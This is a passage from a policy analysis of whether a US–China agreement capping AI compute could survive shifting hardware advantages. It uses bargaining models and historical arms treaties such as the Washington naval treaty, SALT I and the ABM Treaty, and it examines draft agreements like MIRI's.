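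The laggard might also be able to attack the leader's data centres instead of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the paper adds that states have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did over Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

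How much the leader can concede matters as much as how fast power shifts. If the leader can give the laggard no more than 60% of today's stream, the right side of the condition falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and even the slow shift breaks the deal. The leader can easily share money, chips and access to models, but not military superiority. According to an essay in Lawfare, coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation in a war against a rival with unassailable military dominance. A leader that saw the stakes this way would concede little.

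Mere suspicion of a hidden lead can also undermine a deal. Suppose the laggard suspects that the leader has a new chip that will raise its chance of winning by 0.3, but can't tell. If the laggard thinks this is more than about 19% likely, it should race at once, even if the chip doesn't exist. A denial from the leader wouldn't help, because a leader that had the chip would deny it too. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not show the Russians why they were overconfident without revealing its own war plans.

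Uncertainty can also keep a laggard in the deal. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that rivals of the United States may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Rivals that are less certain of these things need less reassurance. In the example, a laggard that put the probability of the new chip at 10% would stay in the deal.

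### From better chips to better odds

The condition is about the chance of winning a race, so applying it to chips requires an assumption about how compute affects that chance. A simple one is that the odds equal the ratio of the two states' compute, so a leader with three times as much compute has a 75% chance of winning. The results below assume d = 0.9 a year and no cost of racing.

| Compute ratio now | Ratio a year later | Rise in the leader's chance | Laggard's loss from waiting | Most the leader can add today | Does the deal hold? |
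|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 (leader improves by 40%, laggard by 20%) | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.4 (laggard stands still) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 3.5 (leader improves by 40%, laggard by 20%) | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.2 (laggard stands still) | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 (new chips double the lead) | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | No |

A state that is already far behind is easier to keep in the deal than an equal that is about to fall behind, because it has less to lose by waiting and the leader has more to give. This is relevant to China, which starts roughly threefold behind in computation per watt. Sudden jumps in the leader's advantage are more dangerous than steady growth, and chips tend to improve in jumps. The numbers depend on how much a compute advantage is assumed to raise the odds of winning. If a small advantage were enough to win most races,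 equals would find it much harder to keep a deal.

The relevant ratio is between what the states could build in a race, which can differ from what they have under the agreement. The leader's chance of winning a race would therefore rise as its chips improved, even under a performance cap.

### Leaving early and leaving late

Shifting power can end an agreement if the laggard leaves early because its position weakens as it waits, or if the leader leaves later because it no longer needs the deal.

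Suppose the two states agree to split the stream equally forever, a race costs each of them 1, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over ten periods. After ten periods, staying in the agreement is worth 5 to the leader and racing is worth 7, so it leaves. The leader already prefers racing to an equal split after four periods, when its chance is 0.62, but it does better by waiting while its chance is still rising. A leader's compliance in the early years is therefore weak evidence that it will stay.

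The laggard can work this out in advance. It can expect about 3.6 if it stays until the leader leaves, but 4 if it races at the start. So it leaves first, and the agreement fails immediately because the laggard expects the leader to leave ten periods later.

Terms that change over time would prevent both failures in this example. The laggard would get 67% of the stream in the first period and three percentage points less each period after that until the leader's chances stopped rising, then 10% from then on. These terms are worth 4 to the laggard, the same as racing, and 6 to the leader, which would get only 4 from racing at the start. Neither side could count on an equal split, even though it looks fairer.

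Threatening the leading state with penalties for leaving is less promising. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a state that expects to gain overwhelming power struggles to make credible promises. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The other, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones. But uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can also make arms control agreements possible, according to a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, as described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

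### Secret advances and the time to respond

The discussion so far has assumed that a state leaves the deal openly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement that one side might break in secret. Two states stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind, and both states' stocks of compute keep growing during the pause. If either state cheats, the other has a limited time to find out and restart its own programme before the cheater benefits.

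That time shrinks as compute grows, even though neither country's AI improves. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Shorter windows require more monitoring to deter cheating, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the deal:

monitoring needed = temptation to cheat / time to respond

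monitoring each side will pay for = gain from the deal / cost of monitoring

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

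The result most relevant to a hardware lead is how long the deal lasts as the leader's prospects in an open race improve. If the leader would win 55% of the control at stake instead of 50%, the deal lasts 11 months. At 60%, it lasts only three. The follower gains less from cooperating when its share is smaller, so cheating becomes more attractive by comparison. A modest improvement in the leader's prospects can shorten the deal more than a large increase in the cost of monitoring.

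Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the model, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still doesn't reach the most advanced level of AI first, because the leader restarts and overtakes it again. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

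### Why inspection can expose as well as reassure

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse more inspection, even though it could help deter cheating. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as how to attack a base or how weak its defences are. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

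In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can respond by attacking or building up its own arms. A deal works only if inspection is thorough enough to deter the first state from cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the second state would rather use the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe, no deal works.

Coe and Vaynman expect this trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods or located near other secrets. AI data centres are large and few, which eases the trade-off, but the other three conditions make it worse. The same chips can serve a company's customers and an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*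 (2025) suggests building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

A hardware lead can also make both states reluctant to allow inspections. The leader may not want inspectors to study the chips that give it an advantage, and the laggard may not want them to see how far behind it is. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it worried that they could reveal its military weaknesses.

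Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But this doesn't solve the commitment problem under a cap on electrical power. In their model, the balance of power shifts only when a state chooses to arm, which the deal forbids. Under the cap, a state that installs better chips becomes stronger without breaking any rule, so even perfect inspection would find no violation to punish.

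Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring under Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese deal, can show whether a state has broken a rule but does not give the state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who benefits from a slowdown. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

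The bargaining condition supports the first part of this criticism more than the second. The condition doesn't include monitoring, so a perfectly monitored deal can still fail. But acceptable terms can exist while power is shifting, if the shift is slow and the leader can concede enough. Friedman's doubt is about how much Washington would concede, which bargaining theory cannot determine. As Friedman notes, AI 2040 itself gives Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

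### Whether a cap slows the shift

The laggard might decline even faster without a deal. The condition assumes that it can lock in today's odds by racing now. If leaving the deal only returns it to ordinary competition, it has to compare how fast it would decline with and without the deal. By the Council on Foreign Relations' estimates, Huawei is already losing ground to Nvidia with no limits in force. A laggard in that position could prefer a power cap that let it fall behind more slowly.

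Slower growth in compute would also give states more time to respond to cheating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. At that rate, a deal between two equal rivals lasts about 12 months if cheating at the start of the pause would take a year to benefit the cheater. If a power cap limited growth to the 40% a year that comes from better chips, the deal would last about 42 months by the same formula, longer than the model's three-year pause. A performance cap would stop installed compute from growing.

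This reply is weaker for a laggard that expects to catch up by itself. If China expected to have its own EUV machines soon after 2030, a cap that slowed both sides could delay a shift in its favour. The United States would then be the declining state and would have its own reasons to leave the deal early.

### Whether both sides fear AI more than each other

If a race might end in catastrophe for everyone, winning it is worth less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each state a payoff of 5 if neither races and 3 if it races alone, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if this were their only problem, because they could talk to each other.

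In the example where the leader's chance jumps by 0.3, suppose the only harm from a race is the risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. If the leader sets the later terms, the laggard will stay in the deal only if it puts this risk at 69% or more. The threshold falls to 18% if the laggard sets the terms. Few governments today would put the risk as high as 69%, but 18% is within the range that some AI researchers consider plausible.

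In other models too, mutual safety can be stable only when the risk of disaster is high. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, both choose to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, either outcome is stable, so each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe.

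Fear may also affect leaders and laggards differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies firms, but states face similar incentives. In one pattern of behaviour it describes, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the lagging firm always races. A laggard in this position would treat the leader's caution as a chance to close the gap.

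Very strong fear of catastrophe can weaken an agreement. A threat to restart development deters cheating only if the other side believes it. Gan finds that if a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join it in a race, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

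### Whether revising the terms is enough

States can also agree to change the limits as power shifts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that parties should monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds that determine which chips an agreement covers. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, concessions a state can take back, and fixed withdrawal periods, so that neither side risks everything on one bargain.

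Frequent reviews alone don't solve the problem, because shorter intervals reduce both the size of each shift in power and what the leader can offer before the next one. If the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.3 over a year, in twelve equal monthly steps, the laggard still loses about 2.8 months' worth of benefits by waiting at the first review, and the leader can add only half a month's worth.

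Slowing the shift itself works better. Fearon points out that a rising state may have good reason to give away some of the source of its new strength, because this can remove its rival's motive to attack. For a compute agreement, that could mean selling the laggard the leader's newest chips, or waiting to install them until the laggard has something similar. Unlike compensating the laggard with money, this would keep it from falling as far behind. But the chips would also help the laggard in a race if the agreement failed, so the leader would have to value the deal more than the advantage it was giving up.

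## How earlier arms limits fared when weapons kept improving

The commitment problem makes a deal fragile if one side grows stronger while keeping to it. Several twentieth-century arms treaties give a rough test of this prediction, because they limited the number or size of weapons while the weapons kept improving.

### Races in numbers and races in quality

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) distinguished races in numbers, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from races in quality, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. He thought races in numbers were more likely to end in war. A race in numbers takes a growing share of each country's money and manpower, so governments have to stir up hostility to justify the burden, and the public eventually demands an end to the race, by negotiation or by fighting. The richer and more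 determined state also tends to pull ahead and stay there, which gives its rival a reason to attack before it falls too far behind.

A race to build better weapons keeps restarting because each new weapon makes the old ones less useful. In 1906 Britain introduced HMS Dreadnought, a faster battleship armed entirely with big guns, and older battleships lost much of their value. In 1908 Germany had 26 battleships of the older type to Britain's 63 (41%), but it had authorised nine of the new type to Britain's 12 (75%). Britain soon outbuilt Germany again, and in later years Germany never had more than 64% of the British number.

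Huntington concluded that treaties should limit the number of weapons but not their quality. He reasoned that governments can control how many weapons they build much more easily than they can control scientific discovery, and that limits on numbers push states towards competing on quality, which is safer. On this view, an agreement that lets weapons improve is working as it should.

The evidence for this is thin. Huntington listed 13 arms races since 1840, of which 12 had finished. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, it added a table classifying each race. Six of the finished races were purely about numbers, and four of those ended in war. The other six involved some improvement in quality, and only one ended in war. But the five races that ended in war led to just two wars, the First and Second World Wars, and Nazi Germany took part in three of those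 races.

Huntington also argued that arms races are most dangerous at the start. By the dates in the essay, the races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, those that ended in arms agreements about 11, and those that gradually faded about 20. If this pattern holds, breakout from a compute agreement would be dangerous partly because it would start a new race.

Later researchers disagreed about whether arms races cause wars. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* found that disputes were more likely to become wars when states were arming, however arms races were measured. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that the link could be direct, indirect or spurious. For example, states that expect a war buy weapons, so arming and war can occur together even if the weapons don't cause the war. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*,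 proposes judging each build-up by whether it is the state's best way to stay secure. In this view, arming is dangerous when it doesn't fit the state's circumstances and leaves it less secure than restraint would have.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new fleets of battleships and battlecruisers (capital ships). At the Washington Conference of 1921–22 they agreed to abandon most of these plans and cap the total tonnage of their capital ships and aircraft carriers. France and Italy accepted lower caps. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers extended the caps to smaller warships.

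| Type of ship | United States, tons | Britain, tons | Japan, tons | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
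| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The Washington treaty limited the quality of warships as well as the quantity. According to the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and states could generally replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. They could add up to 3,000 tons, about a tenth of a typical battleship's weight, to an existing ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions they could not give it bigger guns or thicker side armour. The treaty also called for a conference, to be held eight years after it took effect, to consider whether "technical and scientific developments" required amendments.

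A gap in quality opened even under these rules. John Maurer notes in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that the United States and Japan used the modernisation clause to improve their battleships substantially, while Britain did not. By the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's, although the two had equal tonnage. British officials complained that the Americans were breaking the rules on modernisation.

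Britain stayed in the treaty despite this gap. The two navies still saw each other as possible enemies, but the British government wanted to cut spending, and its admirals projected that the United States could outbuild Britain in an open race. Britain's fleet was slightly inferior under the treaty and would have been much more so without it. The gap was also partly Britain's choice, since it was free to modernise its own ships.

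The United States made a large concession too. By Maurer's account, the building programme it gave up would have made its battle fleet superior to Britain's by the mid-1920s. In return it got immediate equality with Britain and an end to Britain's alliance with Japan. The United States was a rising state giving up some of its future strength, which Fearon suggests can make a deal possible.

In return for Japan's lower ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it hard for either navy to fight near Japan. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann's judgement that the treaty gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". The tonnage ratio therefore understated Japan's position, just as a ratio of FLOP/s can misstate the relative usefulness of two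 states' chips.

### How the naval competition moved elsewhere

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of them. France and Japan also built submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. Hedley Bull, a political scientist cited in Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, later warned Cold War negotiators that the naval limits had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Maurer agrees that competition moved to other ships but points out that cruisers were much cheaper and less provocative than the battleships the treaty had stopped navies from building.

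The London treaty closed much of this gap for the three largest naval powers. They also agreed not to start any replacement battleships until the end of 1936. France and Italy refused the limits on smaller ships, so the other three added an escape clause. Under Article 21 in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a party that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships could exceed its own limits after notifying the others. The others could then increase theirs in proportion.

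A limit on weight also gave designers a reason to understate it. The parties measured "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve boiler water. This was meant to be fair to navies that had to carry more fuel to cross oceans. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. Cheating on this scale gave a ship perhaps a third more weight for guns and armour. The cheating was extensive, but it did not destroy the treaties, and Naval Gazing (2019) considers it unfair to call them ineffective.

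### Why Japan left

Japan's naval staff wanted 70% of American strength, not 60%. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be only 43% stronger if Japan had 70% of its tonnage, but 67% stronger if Japan had 60%. Japan's admirals therefore thought they could win a war at the higher ratio and expected to lose one at the lower.

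The London treaty gave Japan almost exactly 70% of American tonnage in the ships it covered, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States promised to delay three of its own heavy cruisers, which kept Japan slightly above 70% in that class until 1936. Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer shows how badly the compromise split the Japanese government. Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, pointed out that Japan already had more than 80% of American strength in heavy cruisers. He wrote that the issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the treaty anyway, and a nationalist shot him in November 1930.

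In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. An American lead in technology was not the main cause. Huntington argues that Japan left because groups who found the unequal ratio unacceptable had taken control of the country, not because of the ratio itself, which earlier Japanese governments had accepted. Maurer adds that the rise of Chinese nationalism and the Great Depression led Japan into conflict in China and radicalised its politics.

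Still, the ratio gave these groups something to campaign against. An equal power cap on AI compute would at first be less vulnerable to such a campaign, because both states would have the same limit and the lagging state's government could present the treaty as a deal between equals. That would become harder if its public learned that the same electricity gave the leading state five or ten times as much compute.

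### Germany's "pocket battleships"

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited Germany much more tightly. Germany could keep six old battleships and replace them only with ships of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies expected the replacements to be slow coastal defense ships. Germany instead built three fast, long-range warships, which the British press called pocket battleships. Welded hulls and diesel engines saved weight, and each ship carried six 11-inch guns. The Washington treaty allowed cruisers the same tonnage but limited their guns to 8 inches. The German ships had heavier guns than almost any cruiser and were faster than almost any battleship.

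Better engineering explains only part of this, because the ships also exceeded the limit, the first by about 600 tons and the later ones by more. France responded by starting Dunkerque, a battlecruiser of 26,500 tons, so German gains under one treaty led to larger French ships under another.

Germany's repudiation of the treaty's military clauses in March 1935, rather than these three ships, brought down the Versailles limits. Hitler had taken power two years earlier, and the Allies did not force Germany to comply. That June, Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy of up to 35% of British tonnage, a limit that lasted until Germany renounced it in April 1939. Huntington thinks this new limit was possible because aircraft had replaced ships as the decisive weapon between the two countries.

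The pocket battleships are still a useful warning about caps on size. A tight limit on tonnage rewards getting more out of each ton, and the state with the tightest limit has the strongest reason to try. A power cap would likewise make hardware efficiency more valuable to both states than it is today. China would have more reason to improve its chips' performance per watt, which has mattered less while it could use more electricity instead.

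### SALT I and multiple warheads

The closest precedent for a cap on the number of chips is the interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

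The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The American government accepted fewer launchers partly because it had more bombers and partly because it led in a new technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States had begun to deploy Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 1970. It eventually had 550, which carried 1,650 warheads without requiring any extra silos. Its new submarine missiles carried about ten warheads each.

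The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, but each proposed terms that favored itself. The American proposal banned flight tests, which the United States had nearly finished and the Soviet Union had not begun, and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet proposal banned production but allowed tests, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up in technology. Neither side accepted the other's version. A gap in technology can therefore weaken an agreement before anyone signs it, because it determines which rules each side will accept.

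The American lead did not last. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Its missiles were larger, so many of them could carry more warheads than American missiles. SALT I allowed it 308 silos for its heaviest missiles. With ten warheads each, those missiles could carry 3,080 warheads, more than the 2,108 needed to aim two at every American silo. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

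The United States, which led in MIRVs, exploited the gap in the agreement first, but the Soviet Union eventually gained more from it. The Federation of American Scientists' comments on Huntington contrast this with Britain's naval policy. For most of the nineteenth century, Britain avoided introducing any weapon that would make its own fleet obsolete, but it prepared to respond quickly if a rival introduced one. Under that policy, the United States would not have deployed MIRVs in 1970, because the Soviet Union was bound to copy them.

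Unequal improvement in weapons made SALT I less useful, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union left the agreement because of it. Both kept to its limits after it expired in 1977, while they negotiated a successor. The lead was temporary, each side could destroy the other throughout, and launchers remained easy to count.

Negotiators responded by changing what they counted. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads each type could carry. The US Senate never approved it, mainly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both countries largely observed it until 1986. START I, signed in 1991, capped warheads and counted each type of missile as carrying an agreed number of them. This method resembles a performance cap that assigns each type of chip a value in H100-equivalents. The change from counting launchers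 to counting warheads took almost two decades. In that time, AI chips that improved by 40% a year would become several hundred times as efficient, if physical limits allowed it.

### The ABM Treaty

On the day they signed SALT I, the two governments also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side could have two defensive sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Article V also restricted the technology itself by banning the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

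The reasoning was that a state with a good defence might be able to attack first and survive the weakened response, so its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. In 1958, Huntington had been more hopeful about missile defence. He thought an effective anti-missile weapon would be cheaper and less disturbing to peace than building huge numbers of shelters. He also expected bans on innovation to push states back into racing to build more weapons.

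The treaty lasted 30 years, but disputes about technology began long before it ended. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a large missile defence programme that would have included weapons in space. His administration later argued that the treaty allowed tests of space-based systems if they used new physical principles, but the Soviet Union and many American senators rejected this interpretation. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. Both states stayed in the treaty despite these disputes.

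The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and states such as North Korea. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as a crisis. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

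The ABM Treaty is the case that best fits the fear that a technological leader will stay in an agreement only until it no longer needs it. The United States led in missile defence and left when it wanted to use that lead. But its technology had not become decisive, and its interceptors had produced mixed results in tests. The bigger change was political. In the 1980s the Soviet Union could have responded to an American withdrawal by building thousands more warheads. By 2001 Russia was much weaker, and the American government was more worried about other countries. A hardware lead in AI would be most likely to end an agreement under similar conditions, when the leader wanted to use its lead and the other side could do little about it.

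### How chips differ from ships and missiles

The historical cases are reassuring about gaps in quality, but the weapons in them improved much more slowly than AI chips have. If chip efficiency grows by 40% a year, it would improve 15-fold before a review after eight years, like the one in the Washington treaty, and 80-fold over the roughly 13 years that treaty was in force. An AI agreement with similar review periods could be badly out of date before the parties met to revise it.

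Navies also changed slowly because they kept old ships in service. Battleships served for at least 20 years under the Washington treaty, so a better design would have taken decades to spread through a fleet. AI chips are used for frontier training for only about four years, so a state can replace most of its stock with a better design in that time.

Huntington's reason for expecting technological leads to disappear applies less well to chips than to weapons. He noted that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. A rival that makes a one-time improvement five years late has caught up, but chips improve every year, so a rival that stays a fixed number of years behind never does.

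New weapons also gave weaker states a chance to catch up, which new chips have not done. In the 1850s and 1860s France had a smaller navy than Britain but moved faster to steam power and iron armour. In May 1861 it had 15 ironclads built or under construction, while Britain had seven. Britain regained its lead by 1866 because it had more industry. Each generation of chips, by contrast, builds on the manufacturing experience of the one before, so TSMC and its suppliers keep their advantage. A completely different computing technology might give China a chance like France's, but better versions of existing chips are less likely to do so.

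Another large difference between battleships and AI chips is civilian use. Battleships had no commercial use, so limiting them did little harm to the civilian economy and saved governments money. Limits on AI chips would also restrict products that people and companies want. Arms negotiators faced a similar problem with railways at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Russia proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets, and Germany objected that Russia could still build railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than extra soldiers would. Like those railways, an AI data centre can have both civilian and military uses.

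The comparison still holds in other ways. States have reason to expand whatever a limit doesn't count, as they did with cruisers and multiple warheads. Under a compute limit, they could develop better algorithms, add memory or have existing models reason for longer. How much a gap matters also depends on relations between the parties. Britain accepted a better American fleet in the early 1930s, but it would hardly have accepted a better German one so calmly. The United States and China are closer to rivals than the United States and Britain were, so they would probably tolerate only a smaller gap.

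### An objection to counting and capping AI

Some critics think these precedents do not apply to AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and plan a phishing attack at noon, and nothing in an inventory changes in between. They argue that states really compete over chip time, trained models, skilled people and electricity, and that none of these suits inspections or ceilings. (According to a note in the paper, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors.)

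They also expect that US courts and regulators would enforce a treaty, while the Chinese government would ignore it where that was useful. They compare the expected Chinese violations to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. Instead of a treaty, they propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

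The objection is convincing against a treaty that tries to limit how states use AI models, but weaker against limits on hardware. An inspector can count chips without knowing whether the model they run is writing briefs or phishing emails. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe hardware as the most visible of the inputs and say that the chokepoints in its supply "are real". Their strategy also depends on knowing where chips go. If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, the same information would help it check compliance with a cap.

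Dodge and Hochberg are right that current controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to the same chips through cloud services. But leaks weaken unilateral controls as well as treaties, and an agreement could require China to declare its chips and admit inspectors, which export controls cannot do. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the Western advantage in these chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, their strategy would become much weaker within the term of a ten-year agreement.

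The claim that limits would mainly hurt the United States, because China is behind in hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down, depends on the type of limit. It fits a low performance cap, which would take away most of the American advantage in computing power, but not an equal power cap, under which the United States would start with about three times China's compute and might increase its lead. The worry about cheating is harder to answer. The Mogami-class cruisers were about a third too heavy, and other navies could see the ships but couldn't weigh them. A hidden stock of chips could give a state a much larger advantage than the extra weight gave those cruisers.

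## What draft agreements do about improving chips

SALT I did not limit multiple warheads, and closing that gap took almost two decades. People drafting AI agreements already know that chips will improve, and their proposals address this in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would restrict research on better chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets chips improve but sets the same limit on what American and Chinese AI can do. Dean and Larsen would limit the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable.

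### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is written as a full treaty, with articles and commentary. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. These limits don't depend on hardware, so better chips don't loosen them. Developers also can't avoid them by switching to a less precise number format, because the draft counts the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

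The limit on unmonitored clusters requires owners to declare any set of connected chips that exceeds either the combined speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory clause makes it harder to split a forbidden run among many small clusters. It also accounts for some of the progress that a count of FLOP/s misses, since larger memory is one reason newer systems run AI agents better than their rated speed suggests. But it doesn't cover how fast a chip can read its memory.

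A state may have any number of chips in monitored data centres, provided they do permitted work such as running existing models. A hardware lead would matter most here, because the leader could run more copies of its existing models on the same electricity. It could also do more training runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval, although the draft restricts the algorithm research that would make these runs most useful.

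Article VI requires monitoring of chip production, from the fabrication of processors and memory to the installation of finished chips. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, may also limit yearly production so that no state builds up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. The draft gives no figure for this limit.

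Article VIII restricts hardware research, including advances in the fabrication of AI chips and the design of more powerful or more efficient ones. A technical body would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor controlled research but not ban it. The commentary goes further than the article and describes the design of better AI chips as banned.

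Scher and colleagues argue for a freeze on chip improvements because more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. That reason has little to do with the balance between the two countries, but a freeze would also stop the leader's advantage in a breakout from growing, which counting chips by their performance cannot do.

The article leaves two questions open. It restricts research but not production, so a company could presumably keep manufacturing designs it had finished before the agreement began. Nvidia plans its chips years ahead, so the American lead could widen for some time after signing. The draft also doesn't define "advancement". If the Chinese manufacturer SMIC reproduced a process that TSMC had used for years, that would be an advance for China but not for the world. A strict reading would prohibit this and lock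 in China's disadvantage.

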